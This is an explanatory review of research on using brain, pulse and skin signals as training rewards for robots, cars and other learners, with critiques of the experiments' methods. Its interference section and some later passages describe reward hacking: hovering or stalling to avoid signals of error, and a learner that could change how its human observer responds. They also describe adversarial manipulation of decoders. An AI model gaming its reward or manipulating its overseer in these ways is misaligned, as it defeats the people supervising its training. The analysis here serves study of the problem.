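# Human physiological signals as training rewards and how they can be manipulated

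## What are physiological signals, and how can one become a reward?

Physiological computing uses measurements of a person's body as live input to a computer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to brain-computer interfaces, software that responds to a user's emotions, systems that give an operator fewer tasks when mental load is high, health monitoring, and identification by heartbeat or brain activity. In most such systems, a measurement triggers a response and has no further effect, but some researchers use measurements to train a machine. The machine acts while a person watches, and measurements of the person's brain activity, pulse or skin then become the score from which the machine learns. This score replaces or supplements a programmed score or one that the person would otherwise give by pressing a button.

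### What the sensors record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, usually held in a cap. It can time this activity to the millisecond, but each electrode picks up the summed voltage changes of many nerve cells, so it can locate the activity only roughly (Poole and Lee, 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*). The voltages are faint, and other activity easily drowns them out. Eye movements are a particular concern when the person is watching something move. If wrong moves tend to go left and correct moves tend to go right, software may end up detecting where the person looked. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) found in *Errare machinale est* that the studies which checked for this saw little effect, but they still want every study with moving objects to check for it.

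An error-related potential (ErrP) is an EEG response that appears within a fraction of a second when a person perceives an error, their own or a machine's. In cursor experiments that Chavarriaga and colleagues describe, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp peaks about 200 milliseconds after the cursor steps the wrong way, dips at about 250 and reaches a higher peak at about 320. These figures come from averaging many trials and subtracting the response to correct steps. The waveform varies between tasks. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, compared published recordings and could not identify a standard waveform for any type of error. People watching a robot, for instance, showed a peak at 300 milliseconds and a trough at 400. The response also shrinks when attention drops, and it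 is smaller in people who only monitor a device, as a person training a robot mostly does, than in people who control it. Even so, software in one early cursor experiment classified single responses as "error" or "correct" with about 80% accuracy, and such software still worked months after calibration.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood-oxygen changes in the outer brain with infrared light, typically from a headband that shines it through the forehead. It locates activity better than EEG and tolerates more movement. But blood flow responds slowly, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell et al., 2025) puts the delay at 5 to 7 seconds. fNIRS therefore suits sustained states such as mental workload better than split-second reactions.

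Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat glands, and it indicates arousal. Two electrodes on the skin are enough to measure it. The signal has a slow part, which drifts over tens of seconds to minutes, and a fast part, which rises suddenly within a few seconds of a stimulus. Fingers and palms are the standard site because sweat glands are densest there. *Electrodermal Activity Analysis at Different Body Locations* (Gamboa, Varandas and colleagues, 2025) cites 600 to 700 glands per square centimetre on the palms and soles, compared with 20 on the chest. A wristband is more convenient, but the wrist also sweats to cool the body, and dry electrodes can lose contact. *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement* (Peeters, Dirks and colleagues, 2026) compared two different devices strapped to the same wrist and found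 a mean correlation of only 0.30 between their signals. This was across 41 people, after 12 of the original 53 volunteers were excluded because one device or the other gave implausible readings.

*Psychophysiological research in real-world environments* points out that skin conductance alone does not separate pleasant from unpleasant arousal. This is another weakness of EDA as a source of reward, because delight and alarm could produce the same reading, leaving it unclear whether the reward should be positive or negative.

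Photoplethysmography (PPG) is the optical measurement of the blood pulse in the skin. A small lamp lights the tissue, and a detector measures the light that comes back or passes through. This measurement rises and falls with each heartbeat, giving a new value roughly once a second. Watches, rings, finger clips and ear-worn devices carry PPG sensors, according to *Physiological Monitoring Applications of Wearable Multimodal Fusion Systems*. Movement is the main source of noise. In 2020, *Motion Artifact Reduction in Wearable Photoplethysmography Based on Multi-Channel Sensors* described consumer devices as accurate only at rest or during slow walking, and *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* still treated motion as an unsolved problem. The height of each pulse wave is the useful quantity for training. When a person is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the extremities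 to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) show a driving simulator recording in which the wave starts to shrink before the driver hits a wall.

### Rewards, policies and a robot arm reaching for a cup

Suppose a person sits at a table and watches a robot arm learn to reach for a cup. The arm's policy is the rule, learned in training, by which it chooses its next movement from what its camera and joints register. The reward is the number that training makes as large as possible over time. "Over time" matters, because training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at a discounted sum,

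$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the current movement and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ near 0 only the next reward counts. With $\gamma$ near 1 a movement that earns nothing now can still be worth making, provided that it leads to good rewards later.

An engineer could program the simplest possible reward: 1 when the gripper closes on the cup, 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, and it can fail badly because an untrained arm may never touch the cup and so receive only zeros. The arm learns faster from a dense reward, which scores every movement, but someone has to write that reward and foresee that the arm should also avoid the glass vase. The person at the table dislikes the near miss with the vase without having written any rule about it.

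That person cannot watch forever, so researchers can train a reward model to predict the reward and use its predictions in place of the person's responses. For the arm, they would record the person's responses together with the camera images for perhaps an hour, then train the model to predict the response from an image alone. The arm can then practise overnight without the person watching.

Another way to collect judgements is the preference pair: two outputs with a label saying which one the person prefers. Here the outputs are two recorded reaches, A and B. A label of this kind contains no score, but a reward model can learn scores from many of them. In the method that Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, which Poole and Lee set out, the model gives every step of each reach a number and adds these up to totals $S_A$ and $S_B$. The predicted probability that the person prefers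 A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{S_B}}.$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts a preference for A with probability 0.73. Training adjusts the numbers until the model's predictions fit the labels, and the fitted numbers serve as the reward.

### From the body to the learner

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes the closest published counterpart to the cup example, a simulated arm that picks up a can among obstacles. The paper's pipeline has most of the parts that any such system needs.

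When the arm swings too close to the vase, the person notices and their brain produces an ErrP. Electrodes convert it into a stream of voltages, which travels to a computer over a cable or a wireless link. Wireless is now common for body-worn sensors. *Sensors for Context-Aware Smart Healthcare* notes that early EDA devices had wires and that many current wristbands and finger straps do not. Filtering comes next. Kim and colleagues reduced the recordings from 1,000 samples a second to 256, kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 hertz, and cut out two-second windows aligned to the moment when the person saw what the robot had done.

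Each window then goes into the decoder, the model that turns a raw physiological signal into a label or score. Their decoder is a small neural network that outputs the probability $p$ that the window contains an ErrP. The reward is $1 - p$, so a window with an 80% probability of containing an ErrP gives a reward of 0.2. They combine this with rewards for completing the task and penalties for collisions. A common general form is $r' = r + \beta h$, where $r$ is the task's own reward, $h$ is the decoded feedback and $\beta$ is a weight that the researchers choose. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) varies that weight for a robot arm reaching past obstacles. Finally, the learner stores the reward with the movement that led to it and updates the policy. In the algorithm that Kim and colleagues use, the learner can reuse the same stored reward many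 times.

A delay in the signal can make it hard to use as a reward, because the reward has to be credited to the movement that caused it. An fNIRS signal takes five to seven seconds to respond, and a robot arm that makes ten small movements a second will have made 50 to 70 more by then. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used four-second windows in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* and left a proper treatment of the delay to future work.

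The number's meaning depends on the labels used to train the decoder, which differ even between studies that describe them in similar terms. Kim and colleagues labelled each window by whether the robot had actually made an error. Santaniello and colleagues rated the robot's actions against a near-optimal policy, and they concede that these labels may not match what the participant thought. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, asked participants to press a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", the closest of these labels to a preference. In McDuff and Kapoor's driving work, the target was pulse height itself, with no human judgment involved.

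When no ErrP appears, a system can treat its absence as missing feedback or as approval. Many of the systems that Poole and Lee review treat it as approval, and the formula $1 - p$ has the same effect. A person who has stopped looking at the arm produces no ErrPs, so the arm would receive close to full reward whatever it did.

### Four uses of the same signal

The most direct use is live reward, in which a person watches the learner and each decoded response feeds the next update. Early experiments used real-time ErrPs this way to teach robots simple choices, such as which of five objects to pick. Some work described as live reward is not live. Kim and colleagues replayed EEG from 12 people who had earlier watched a different robot, and Santaniello and colleagues also used recordings. Replay is a reasonable test of whether a noisy decoder can support learning, but it leaves out how the person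 responds as the robot changes.

A reward model removes the person by design. McDuff and Kapoor recorded the finger pulse of four people, each driving for about 20 minutes in a simulator, and trained a network to predict pulse height from the view through the windscreen. A simulated car then learned to drive with the network's output as part of its reward,

$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1 - \lambda)\tilde{r},$$

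where $r$ rewards the task (speed, say), $\tilde{r}$ is the predicted pulse height, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The drivers had gone home, but whatever their recordings contained, including noise, shaped every later hour of training.

Physiological signals can also supply preference labels for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Poole and Lee describe a way to get such a label from an ErrP. The person watches two clips and privately picks a favourite, and the computer then selects one of the two at random. An error response means that the computer selected the clip the person did not pick.

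In the remaining use, no model is trained on the signal once the decoder is ready. Zhang and colleagues show a person a generated image and decode the EEG into a probability of satisfaction. The system keeps the image if the probability is at least 0.5. Otherwise, a second model critiques the image and rewrites the prompt, and the generator tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Neither model's weights change, so a wrong reading leads to an unnecessary image or lets a poor one through, and the next user starts with the same system.

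### Why researchers want this

Asking people for feedback is slow, and learning from preferences took around 5,500 comparisons for some Atari video games. Button presses and comparisons also interrupt whatever the person is doing and add mental load, which is Kim and colleagues' main complaint. Implicit feedback, which is read from a person's reactions rather than given on purpose, could reduce that burden. It could even let someone demonstrate a task while their own ErrPs mark the mistakes, which is hard to do with a button.

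Decoders reduce labelling less than they first appear to, because they need labels themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each participant rated 130 images by hand to provide them. Decoders also transfer poorly between people, so each user needs a calibration session. In 2025, Santaniello and colleagues found that a small sample of a new person's data raised the average score of their two-class decoders by 17%. Poole and Lee consider it unproven that brain feedback arrives faster than explicit feedback.

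Dense feedback is a better-grounded reason to use physiological signals as rewards. The pulse changes throughout a drive, while a crash happens only once, at the end. McDuff and Kapoor argue that the pulse often signals danger early enough to be useful, even when no crash follows.

The strongest moral reason for this work is to help people who cannot speak or move, for example because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. They may have clear preferences but no way to type them. Chavarriaga and colleagues report an encouraging spelling experiment in which people with ALS produced ErrPs much like those of healthy people, but it used ErrPs to correct letters, not to train a policy. Zhang and colleagues name ALS as the reason for their work, but they recorded ten healthy participants.

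### Where someone or something could interfere

Three parties could distort what arrives at the end of the chain: an outsider, the measured person, and the learner itself.

| Link | Who could interfere there |
|---|---|
| Body | The measured person; the learner, through the behaviour it shows the person; an outsider who controls the surroundings |
| Sensor | The measured person; an outsider with physical access |
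| Wireless link | An outsider |
| Filtering and decoder | An outsider, either during use or earlier, through the decoder's training data |
| Reward or reward model | An outsider with access to stored recordings or labels; the learner, by reaching situations that the model scores too highly |
| Learner's stored experience | An outsider with access to the training computer |

Wu and colleagues are concerned with an attacker who deliberately alters the examples a decoder trains on or those it later receives. The attacker might be an insider who knows every parameter, or a customer who buys the same commercial headset and experiments with it at home.

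The person being measured can change the signal without technical access. People who see their own skin conductance can learn to change it, and relaxation training already relies on this. ErrPs, which Kim and colleagues describe as automatic and involuntary, should be harder to control, but their size depends on attention, and anyone can look away. These changes don't require an intention to deceive, since a bored person may also stop paying attention.

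Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the reward, without any intention on the learner's part. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a loophole in its reward. Poole and Lee give the standard example of a cleaning robot that gets more reward by making a mess and then cleaning it up. If $1 - p$ were its only reward, the arm at the table could do well by hovering gently near the cup and never doing anything that looked like a mistake. A task reward for grasping the cup discourages this particular behaviour. Only live training can reveal whether a policy can also change how the person responds, because the responses in a recording are already fixed.

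## Can brain responses to a machine's mistakes train it?

Researchers have used brain responses to train game-playing programs, simulated cars and robot arms, and most report better results than without the brain signal. But almost all of this training used stored recordings. In a 2025 experiment that used people's live EEG as the reward, the learning algorithm found the right answer no more often than chance.

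### Calibrating a decoder

The dip in an ErrP is called the error-related negativity, and the later peak is called the error positivity. Poole and Lee place the dip between 80 and 300 milliseconds after the event and the peak between 200 and 500. Their plot of one person's response averages 185 trials, but a learner needs a score after every action, so the decoder has to use a single window of EEG.

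Calibration gives the decoder labelled examples. A person watches a machine make both correct moves and mistakes in a task where the experimenters know the correct action, and they label each EEG window "error" or "correct". Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, used a game called Catch, in which a cart moves left or right to meet a falling egg, so the right move is always obvious. They kept frequencies between 0.5 and 40 hertz, cut an 800-millisecond window around each move, and averaged the error and correct windows separately to get two templates. For each window, the software then measures how the signals at the electrodes vary together and how they vary with the templates. A regression turns those measurements into a score. They set the score threshold for "error" to give the most correct answers on the calibration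 data.

There are several ways to put the result into the reward. The simplest version that Xu and colleagues tried subtracts a penalty whenever the decoder detects an error. The $1 - p$ formula of Kim and colleagues needs no threshold and keeps the decoder's uncertainty. Their follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, centres the score on zero before adding it to the task's own reward, $r_{\text{env}}$:

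$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

With a weight $\alpha$ of 0.3, a window with an 80% probability of containing an ErrP lowers the arm's reward by 0.09, and a window that the decoder cannot classify ($p = 0.5$) leaves the reward unchanged. Under $1 - p$, that unclassified window adds 0.5 before weighting, which increases the incentive to hover near the cup instead of grasping it.

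### From a 2010 proposal to faster game-playing

In *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals*, Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez (2010) proposed taking a robot's reward from the brain activity of someone watching it. They argued that this would spare users from typing in a reward on every trial and might capture judgements specific to each user. They had people watch a robot perform a task correctly or wrongly, and showed that software could classify the brain responses.

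Three years later, in *Shared Control of a Robot Using EEG-Based Feedback Signals*, Iturrate and colleagues (2013) had a robot in a grid world work out which target an observer had in mind and reach it, with error potentials as the only feedback. They described their results with a real mobile robot as preliminary. The work continued in 2015 with a live experiment in which twelve people watched a cursor, then a simulated robot and then a real robot arm. Robohub's *Teaching a brain controlled robotic prosthetic to learn from its mistakes* reports that the time needed to find a target fell as the experiment went on. These systems were closed loops, but their tasks were small. In the grid world, for example, the feedback only had to identify a goal.

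A later study, which Downes.ca summarises, is closer to the example of the arm and the vase. People steered a robot arm with a joystick while a routine kept it clear of obstacles, and their ErrPs adjusted how that routine behaved. The system could learn a user's preference from fewer than five demonstrations. This is much easier than learning to move, because the feedback only tunes the settings of a routine that already works.

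In *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017) used a different brain response to try to make a simulated car slow down beside things its passenger found interesting. Their data came from ten people in an earlier study, who had ridden through virtual streets and counted objects of an assigned category. A decoder used each person's EEG, pupil size and gaze time to label each object "target" or "non-target". Image-matching software then corrected some labels and labelled objects the person had never seen. The car gained 1 point for staying between 5 and 60 metres behind the car in front and lost 10 for leaving that range. It gained 3 near a target and lost 1 near anything else.

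The trained cars kept targets in view about 20% longer than non-targets. For two of the ten people, the car learned no preference because the decoder labelled about 95% and 99% of the non-targets as targets, compared with less than 3% for everyone else. Shih and colleagues also trained a car on a random decoder, and it treated all objects much the same. That control is good evidence that the labels caused the change in driving, but weaker evidence about people's preferences, because the experimenters had told them what to count. While the car learned, software generated right and wrong labels at random, at the rates measured for each person, instead of using live EEG.

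Xu and colleagues tried to use brain responses to speed up an agent's learning. Five people watched the agent play simple grid games, making one move every 1.5 seconds. In the hardest game, Maze, the agent had to find a fixed target on a ten-by-ten grid and received a reward only at the end. One version of the training used a decoded brain response for every move, about 2,070 per person on average. In the other, people watched 20 games before training began, and the researchers fitted a reward function to the roughly 506 responses this produced. The second version needed 75.56% fewer responses and still learned faster than the first. Xu and colleagues reported an overall speed-up of 2.25 times over an agent with no brain feedback. Each run continued until the agent had won 32 games in a row, so all of the gain was in speed.

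Only the second version fits comfortably into a real session. The sessions lasted less than 15 minutes, enough time for at most 600 moves, so the runs with 2,070 responses presumably reused recordings.

Xu and colleagues multiplied the brain-based reward by $3e^{-e/80}$, where the $e$ in the exponent is the number of games played so far. The weight starts at 3 and falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. Brain feedback therefore guides early exploration, and the game's own score determines the agent's final behavior. Removing this decay made training less stable. Reducing the weight over time is an easy precaution against wrong labels and deserves wider use, although it only works if the task has a trustworthy score of its own.

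They also claim that ErrPs label errors better than button presses do. When online workers watched the maze and pressed keys, those who kept up caught 53% of the wrong moves at 1.5 seconds per move and 22% at half a second. But these workers were anonymous and at home, while the EEG volunteers were in a laboratory, so any difference in accuracy could partly reflect how hard people tried.

### A robot arm and twelve stored recordings

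Kim and colleagues' simulated arm had a harder task because it had to carry a can past obstacles to a marked spot. One version trained on a sparse reward for success, with penalties for collisions. A second also received engineered points for staying close to an ideal path. A third used decoded EEG in place of those points.

After 150,000 steps, the success rates were 0% for the sparse reward, 54% for the engineered one and 39% for EEG. Kim and colleagues describe the last two as comparable, which overstates the EEG result, but 39% is still far better than 0%. The sparse arm had barely started to learn by then, so the experiment can't show whether it would have caught up with more training. The EEG-trained arm's paths were no more efficient than the sparse arm's (0.59 against 0.60, with 0.74 for the engineered reward). Kim and colleagues say the aim was to follow the user's preferences, not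 the shortest path, but the people in the recordings had never seen this arm and so had no preferences about its path.

The follow-up used a seven-joint arm, recordings from the same twelve people and 250,000 steps. Here the sparse reward alone was enough for some success, and the study examined how much weight to give the brain signal.

| Weight on brain feedback ($\alpha$) | Success rate | Average collisions |
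|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

When the brain feedback had a moderate weight, the arm learned faster and finished with a higher success rate. At a weight of 0.5, it did worse than with no brain feedback and also had the fewest collisions, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. The standard deviations of the success rates are around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means most trained arms succeeded either nearly every time or hardly ever, and the averages describe few of them well.

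In the earlier study, the highest weight tried, 0.7, had worked best. The two papers use different formulas, so their weights can't be compared directly, but there is no setting that a designer could copy. Finding a good one means trying several and measuring the success rate. That requires an objective measure of success, but the method is meant for tasks where such a measure is hard to write.

A more serious problem is how these two studies paired the recordings with the movements of a simulated arm, which the people recorded never watched. Neither paper explains how the software chose an EEG window for each movement, and the follow-up says only that windows streamed through the decoder in sequence. If a rule matched "error" windows to the arm's errors, the software had already judged each movement, and the EEG only added realistic noise to that judgement. If there was no such rule, the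 feedback was unrelated to what the arm did, and the improvement must have come from something else.

Kim and colleagues found that the arm improved even with recordings from people whose decoders were weak, which they interpret as robustness. But one would expect the same result if the content of the signal mattered little. Neither paper reports a run with a random decoder, like the one Shih and colleagues included, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

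### Braking drivers and the problem of surprise

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) first took measurements from people and then trained a car without them present. They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality headset with a steering wheel and pedals, but excluded 12 from the analysis because of motion sickness or lack of engagement. Each person followed a car that braked without warning every few seconds, and believed that another car was close behind.

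The brain response is the P3, a positive peak that appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. Zhuang and colleagues divided the responses to braking events into strong and weak at a threshold of 1.7 microvolts, chosen to give two equal groups. A small neural network then learned to predict the group from short sequences of road images, with 82% accuracy. While the simulated car learned to drive, this network scored each moment, and the training software subtracted that score from the reward. The rest of the reward consisted of a 100-point penalty for a crash, a 1-point penalty for standing still and a term for keeping a sensible distance.

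After training, the cars were tested in a simulated town they had not trained in. The driving score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions. In the braking task, the car with the predicted brain response scored 79. The same learning algorithm without it scored 16, a car that imitated human drivers scored 55, and a car trained on ordinary preference labels scored 66. On left turns through traffic, the car with the predicted brain response scored 57, compared with 45 for the same algorithm without it, 29 for the imitating car and 49 for the car trained on preference labels.

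The comparison with preference labels is the most interesting, because collecting those labels took three people about ten hours and 2,000 comparisons, but it is also the least certain. Each method had only five training runs, and in the braking task the standard deviations were 31 and 39 points, so a lead of 13 could easily be luck. The lead over the car with no brain-based term is much harder to dismiss as luck.

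It is less clear how much the EEG itself contributed. The network receives only images, so it may have learned little more than to predict a strong response when the car in front is close, a rule an engineer could have written directly. A network trained on the time left before a collision, and used as a penalty in the same way, would have been a useful comparison.

The P3 is also a reason for the main objection to this line of work, that these responses signal a violated expectation rather than disapproval. Zhuang and colleagues cite findings that an unexpected event can produce a P3-like response even when it is irrelevant to the task. This does no harm in their braking scenario, because every surprise is a car stopping ahead. But if a car swerved around a child the passenger hadn't seen, the passenger would be severely frightened, and a reward based on surprise would punish the swerve.

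An ErrP decoder has the same problem because of how it is calibrated. The errors that people see during calibration are both wrong and unexpected, and the decoder learns whatever separates them from correct actions, so it could be detecting either property. One could test this by showing people good and bad actions, each in an expected and a surprising version, and checking which ones the decoder flags. None of these training experiments did so.

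The other half of the objection is that harm nobody notices produces no response. In Xu and colleagues' data from twelve people watching the maze game, the decoder caught 77% of the errors in which the agent moved to a wrong square and 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed where it was. Of the ten errors it detected most reliably, nine were wrong moves. The gap in detection rates is small, but the game made inaction easy to see. A household robot that fails to turn off the stove would give a viewer much less to react to, and damage that appears an hour later would produce no response when the reward is due.

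The observer's expectations also change during training. According to Poole and Lee, rarer events trigger a larger P3. If ErrPs behave the same way, an untrained arm that gets most movements wrong will evoke weak responses, because its observer already expects it to fail. The feedback would then be weakest when the arm has the most to learn. Studies that replay recordings can't detect this effect.

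None of this rules out using ErrPs as a reward. People are often safer near a robot that behaves as they expect, and for some products, meeting expectations is the goal.

### A live test in virtual reality

*Neuroadaptive haptics* (Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues, 2025) used a task of that kind. People wearing a vibrating glove picked up virtual objects, and the system had to find the feedback that felt most like real life. The object always changed colour when grasped, and some trials added a sound, a vibration or both. Fourteen people each completed 140 trials and rated every one on a slider. During a break of five to ten minutes, the software trained a decoder for each person, using their EEG from the 600 milliseconds after each grasp.

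A learning algorithm then chose the feedback for each new trial. In one block its reward came from the slider, and in the other from the decoder, with the person measured live. The algorithm stopped once it had chosen the same option five times in a row. Eight people provided usable data from both blocks.

The decoder's average F1 score was 0.8, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a decoder's "yes" answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. With two classes of equal size, a decoder that always answers "yes" scores 0.67, so the accuracy of 70% is a clearer measure of this decoder's performance.

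With rewards from the EEG, the learner settled on the person's highest-rated option in two of eight cases, the number expected from picking among the four options at random. With rewards from the slider, it succeeded in three of eight, so the brain signal was not the only problem. Gehrke and colleagues blame the short runs, often only 25 to 30 choices, and ratings that changed during the session. Ratings for plain colour and for vibration rose gradually as people got used to them. The options may also have been too similar, since ratings differed clearly only between vibration and sound.

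This experiment therefore gives no evidence that EEG improved speed or final performance. The abstract of the preprint by Gehrke and colleagues described the two sources of reward as comparable, while the published abstract reports instability with both. The average number of choices before stopping was the same for both, but it varied too much between people for the statistical test to establish that the two were equivalent.

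It is also somewhat unclear what the decoder detected. Touch and sound produce brain responses whatever the person thinks of them. People tended to rate vibration highly, so a decoder could do fairly well by recognising that the glove had vibrated. The researchers subtracted the first 50 milliseconds after the grasp to remove the physical noise of the vibration, but that doesn't remove the brain's later response to it.

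### New people and later sessions

Although decoders generally transfer poorly between people, the results for ErrPs are fairly encouraging. Kim and colleagues trained each decoder on eleven people and tested it on the twelfth. Accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people, but only slightly above chance for some. All twelve did the same experiment with the same robot, which probably helped.

When Xu and colleagues tested transfer between games, the decoder's performance depended on the game used to calibrate it. They measured the probability that the decoder gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct move, so guessing would score 0.5. On Maze, a decoder trained on Maze scored 0.89, one trained on Catch scored 0.81, and one trained on Wobble, a game in which a cursor moves left or right towards a target, scored 0.69.

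The 82% accuracy in the driving study is weak evidence of accuracy on new drivers. According to the supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, the data were split randomly into training and test sets, so trials from the same driver could appear in both.

fNIRS decoders transfer much worse. For a paper at the AI conference AAAI 2026, Santaniello and colleagues recorded 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching sessions, the software made the agent fail on purpose. When the decoders had already seen data from the same people, the average F1 was 67% for two classes (optimal or suboptimal) and 46% for three (with "worst-case" added). Guessing would give 50% and 33%.

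The decoders did no better than guessing on people whose data wasn't used in training, with scores averaging about 49% and 29% across the six conditions. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the new person's data raised these averages to about 55% and 41%. The 17% improvement for two classes is therefore a rise from just below chance to just above it.

Even the scores for familiar people may be inflated. The windows were 5 to 7 seconds long and started every 1 to 2 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. Unless the split between training and test data kept neighbouring windows together, the test data would have contained pieces of the training data. This overlap might help explain why models predicting the exact size of the agent's error did very well on familiar people and failed on new ones. The paper did not train an agent on these signals, so there is no learning gain to compare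 with the EEG studies. Another obstacle is that participants found it boring to watch the lander and Flappy Bird play by themselves.

A decoder can also go out of date for the person it was calibrated on. For some participants in the haptics study, about ten minutes passed between calibration and live use, and Gehrke and colleagues suspect that this was long enough for the signal to shift. They suggest recalibrating between blocks. Kim and colleagues kept their decoder fixed during training but left open the possibility of updating it occasionally.

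Recalibration needs new labels, and asking the person for them brings back the interruptions that implicit feedback was supposed to avoid. The machine could instead make deliberate mistakes and record the person's response. This is harmless with a cursor on a screen, but a robot arm could break a nearby object.

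## Can pulse, heart rate and sweating serve as rewards?

Pulse, heart rate and sweating can serve as rewards when the bodily state is itself the goal, as in exercise at a moderate heart rate. They are much less reliable as signs of approval, because fear and delight can change them in the same direction. Their advantage is that a sensor can measure a quantity such as the height of a pulse wave directly, whereas an ErrP decoder has to learn from labelled errors, although a designer still has to decide whether a high reading is good.

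### Learning to drive from four people's pulses

In *Visceral Machines*, the driving experiment that started this line of work, the four drivers had to find the exit of a virtual maze of walls and ramps. McDuff and Kapoor scaled each driver's pulse wave heights to a range of 0 to 1 over the whole drive. They used the first three quarters of each drive to train the network that predicts pulse height and the last quarter to test it.

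The table gives the typical size of the errors (the root mean square) on the 0-to-1 scale. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Driver | Stress the driver reported | Network's error | Error of random guesses | Error of always guessing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lot | 0.189 | 0.339 | 0.178 |
| 2 | A lot | 0.100 | 0.370 | 0.231 |
| 3 | A little | 0.102 | 0.336 | 0.172 |
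| 4 | A little | 0.116 | 0.310 | 0.113 |

McDuff and Kapoor compared the network only with random guesses, which is a low bar. A harder test is a program that ignores the image and always answers 0.5. If the random guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average squared error is exactly 1/12 larger than that program's, so for driver 1 the program's error would be

$$\sqrt{0.339^2 - \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 0.178.$$

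On that assumption, the network did slightly worse than the constant answer for drivers 1 and 4 and much better for drivers 2 and 3. But the paper doesn't define its random guesses. If they came from each driver's own recorded values, the network would beat the constant answer for all four drivers. This matters because the published driving results use driver 1's network, which had the largest error, though McDuff and Kapoor say the other networks gave similar results.

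The simulated car then learned to steer through the maze in three tasks, in which the task reward $r$ was the car's speed, its distance from the starting point, or 10 points for reaching a goal. A collision subtracted 10 points and ended the attempt. The combined reward was $\lambda r + (1 - \lambda)\tilde{r}$, so the car learned from the task reward alone when $\lambda$ was 1 and from the predicted pulse alone when $\lambda$ was 0. In all three tasks, the car learned faster with intermediate values than with either extreme. The best value varied with the task, but 0.25 worked well.

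With $\lambda$ close to 0, the car stayed safe by barely moving. The formula encourages this because the predicted pulse height is never negative, so every moment without a crash can add reward, and a crash stops the reward. If the network always output 0.5 and the discount factor $\gamma$ were 0.99, avoiding a crash forever would be worth $0.5 / (1 - 0.99) = 50$, whatever else the car did. A network that had learned nothing about danger could therefore still make the car more cautious. The paper doesn't report a run with a constant bonus in place of the predicted pulse, which would have shown how much of the caution came from the drivers' physiological responses.

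McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the pulse's share of the reward during training, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/N$ in attempt number $N$. The pulse supplies the whole reward in the first attempt, half in the second and about 1% in the 95th. Cars trained this way drove for longer before crashing than cars trained with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.25. Most of the drop happens within the first 20 attempts, so the early training in avoiding walls must have had a lasting effect.

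In another comparison, McDuff and Kapoor replaced the predicted pulse with a hand-written reward, $1 - e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the exact distance to the wall. The later study of braking drivers lacked this kind of control. The car with the pulse reward earned more reward on the speed task and lasted longer. Because the distance formula also rewards every moment without a crash, the result suggests that the network contributed more than a bonus for survival. McDuff and Kapoor believe that it had learned context, such as the danger of turning at high speed. But the distance formula flattens out quickly, already giving 0.95 at 3 units from the wall, so the car gets almost no warning until it is very close. A more gradual formula might have done as well as the pulse reward.

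A study of four drivers in one maze is enough to show that a reward built from pulse recordings can speed up learning in that maze, but not how well the method would work with other drivers. The paper's error bars show only the variation between ten training runs, all based on one man's recording. Hand movement could also explain part of the signal. If the drivers steered with the hand that wore the sensor, tight turns near walls would have disturbed the reading at the same moments that looked dangerous.

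### What makes skin conductance hard to use

Skin conductance rises when the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, activates the sweat glands. Sweat is salty, so as it fills the ducts and dampens the skin, a small voltage between two electrodes drives more current. *A short review and primer on electrodermal activity in human computer interaction* (Cowley and Torniainen, 2016) argues that researchers should revise the traditional ways of interpreting this signal.

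EDA responds slowly, so matching a response to the action that caused it is difficult, as it is with fNIRS. *Context conditioning in humans using commercially available immersive Virtual Reality* searched for the largest change up to 4.9 seconds after each event.

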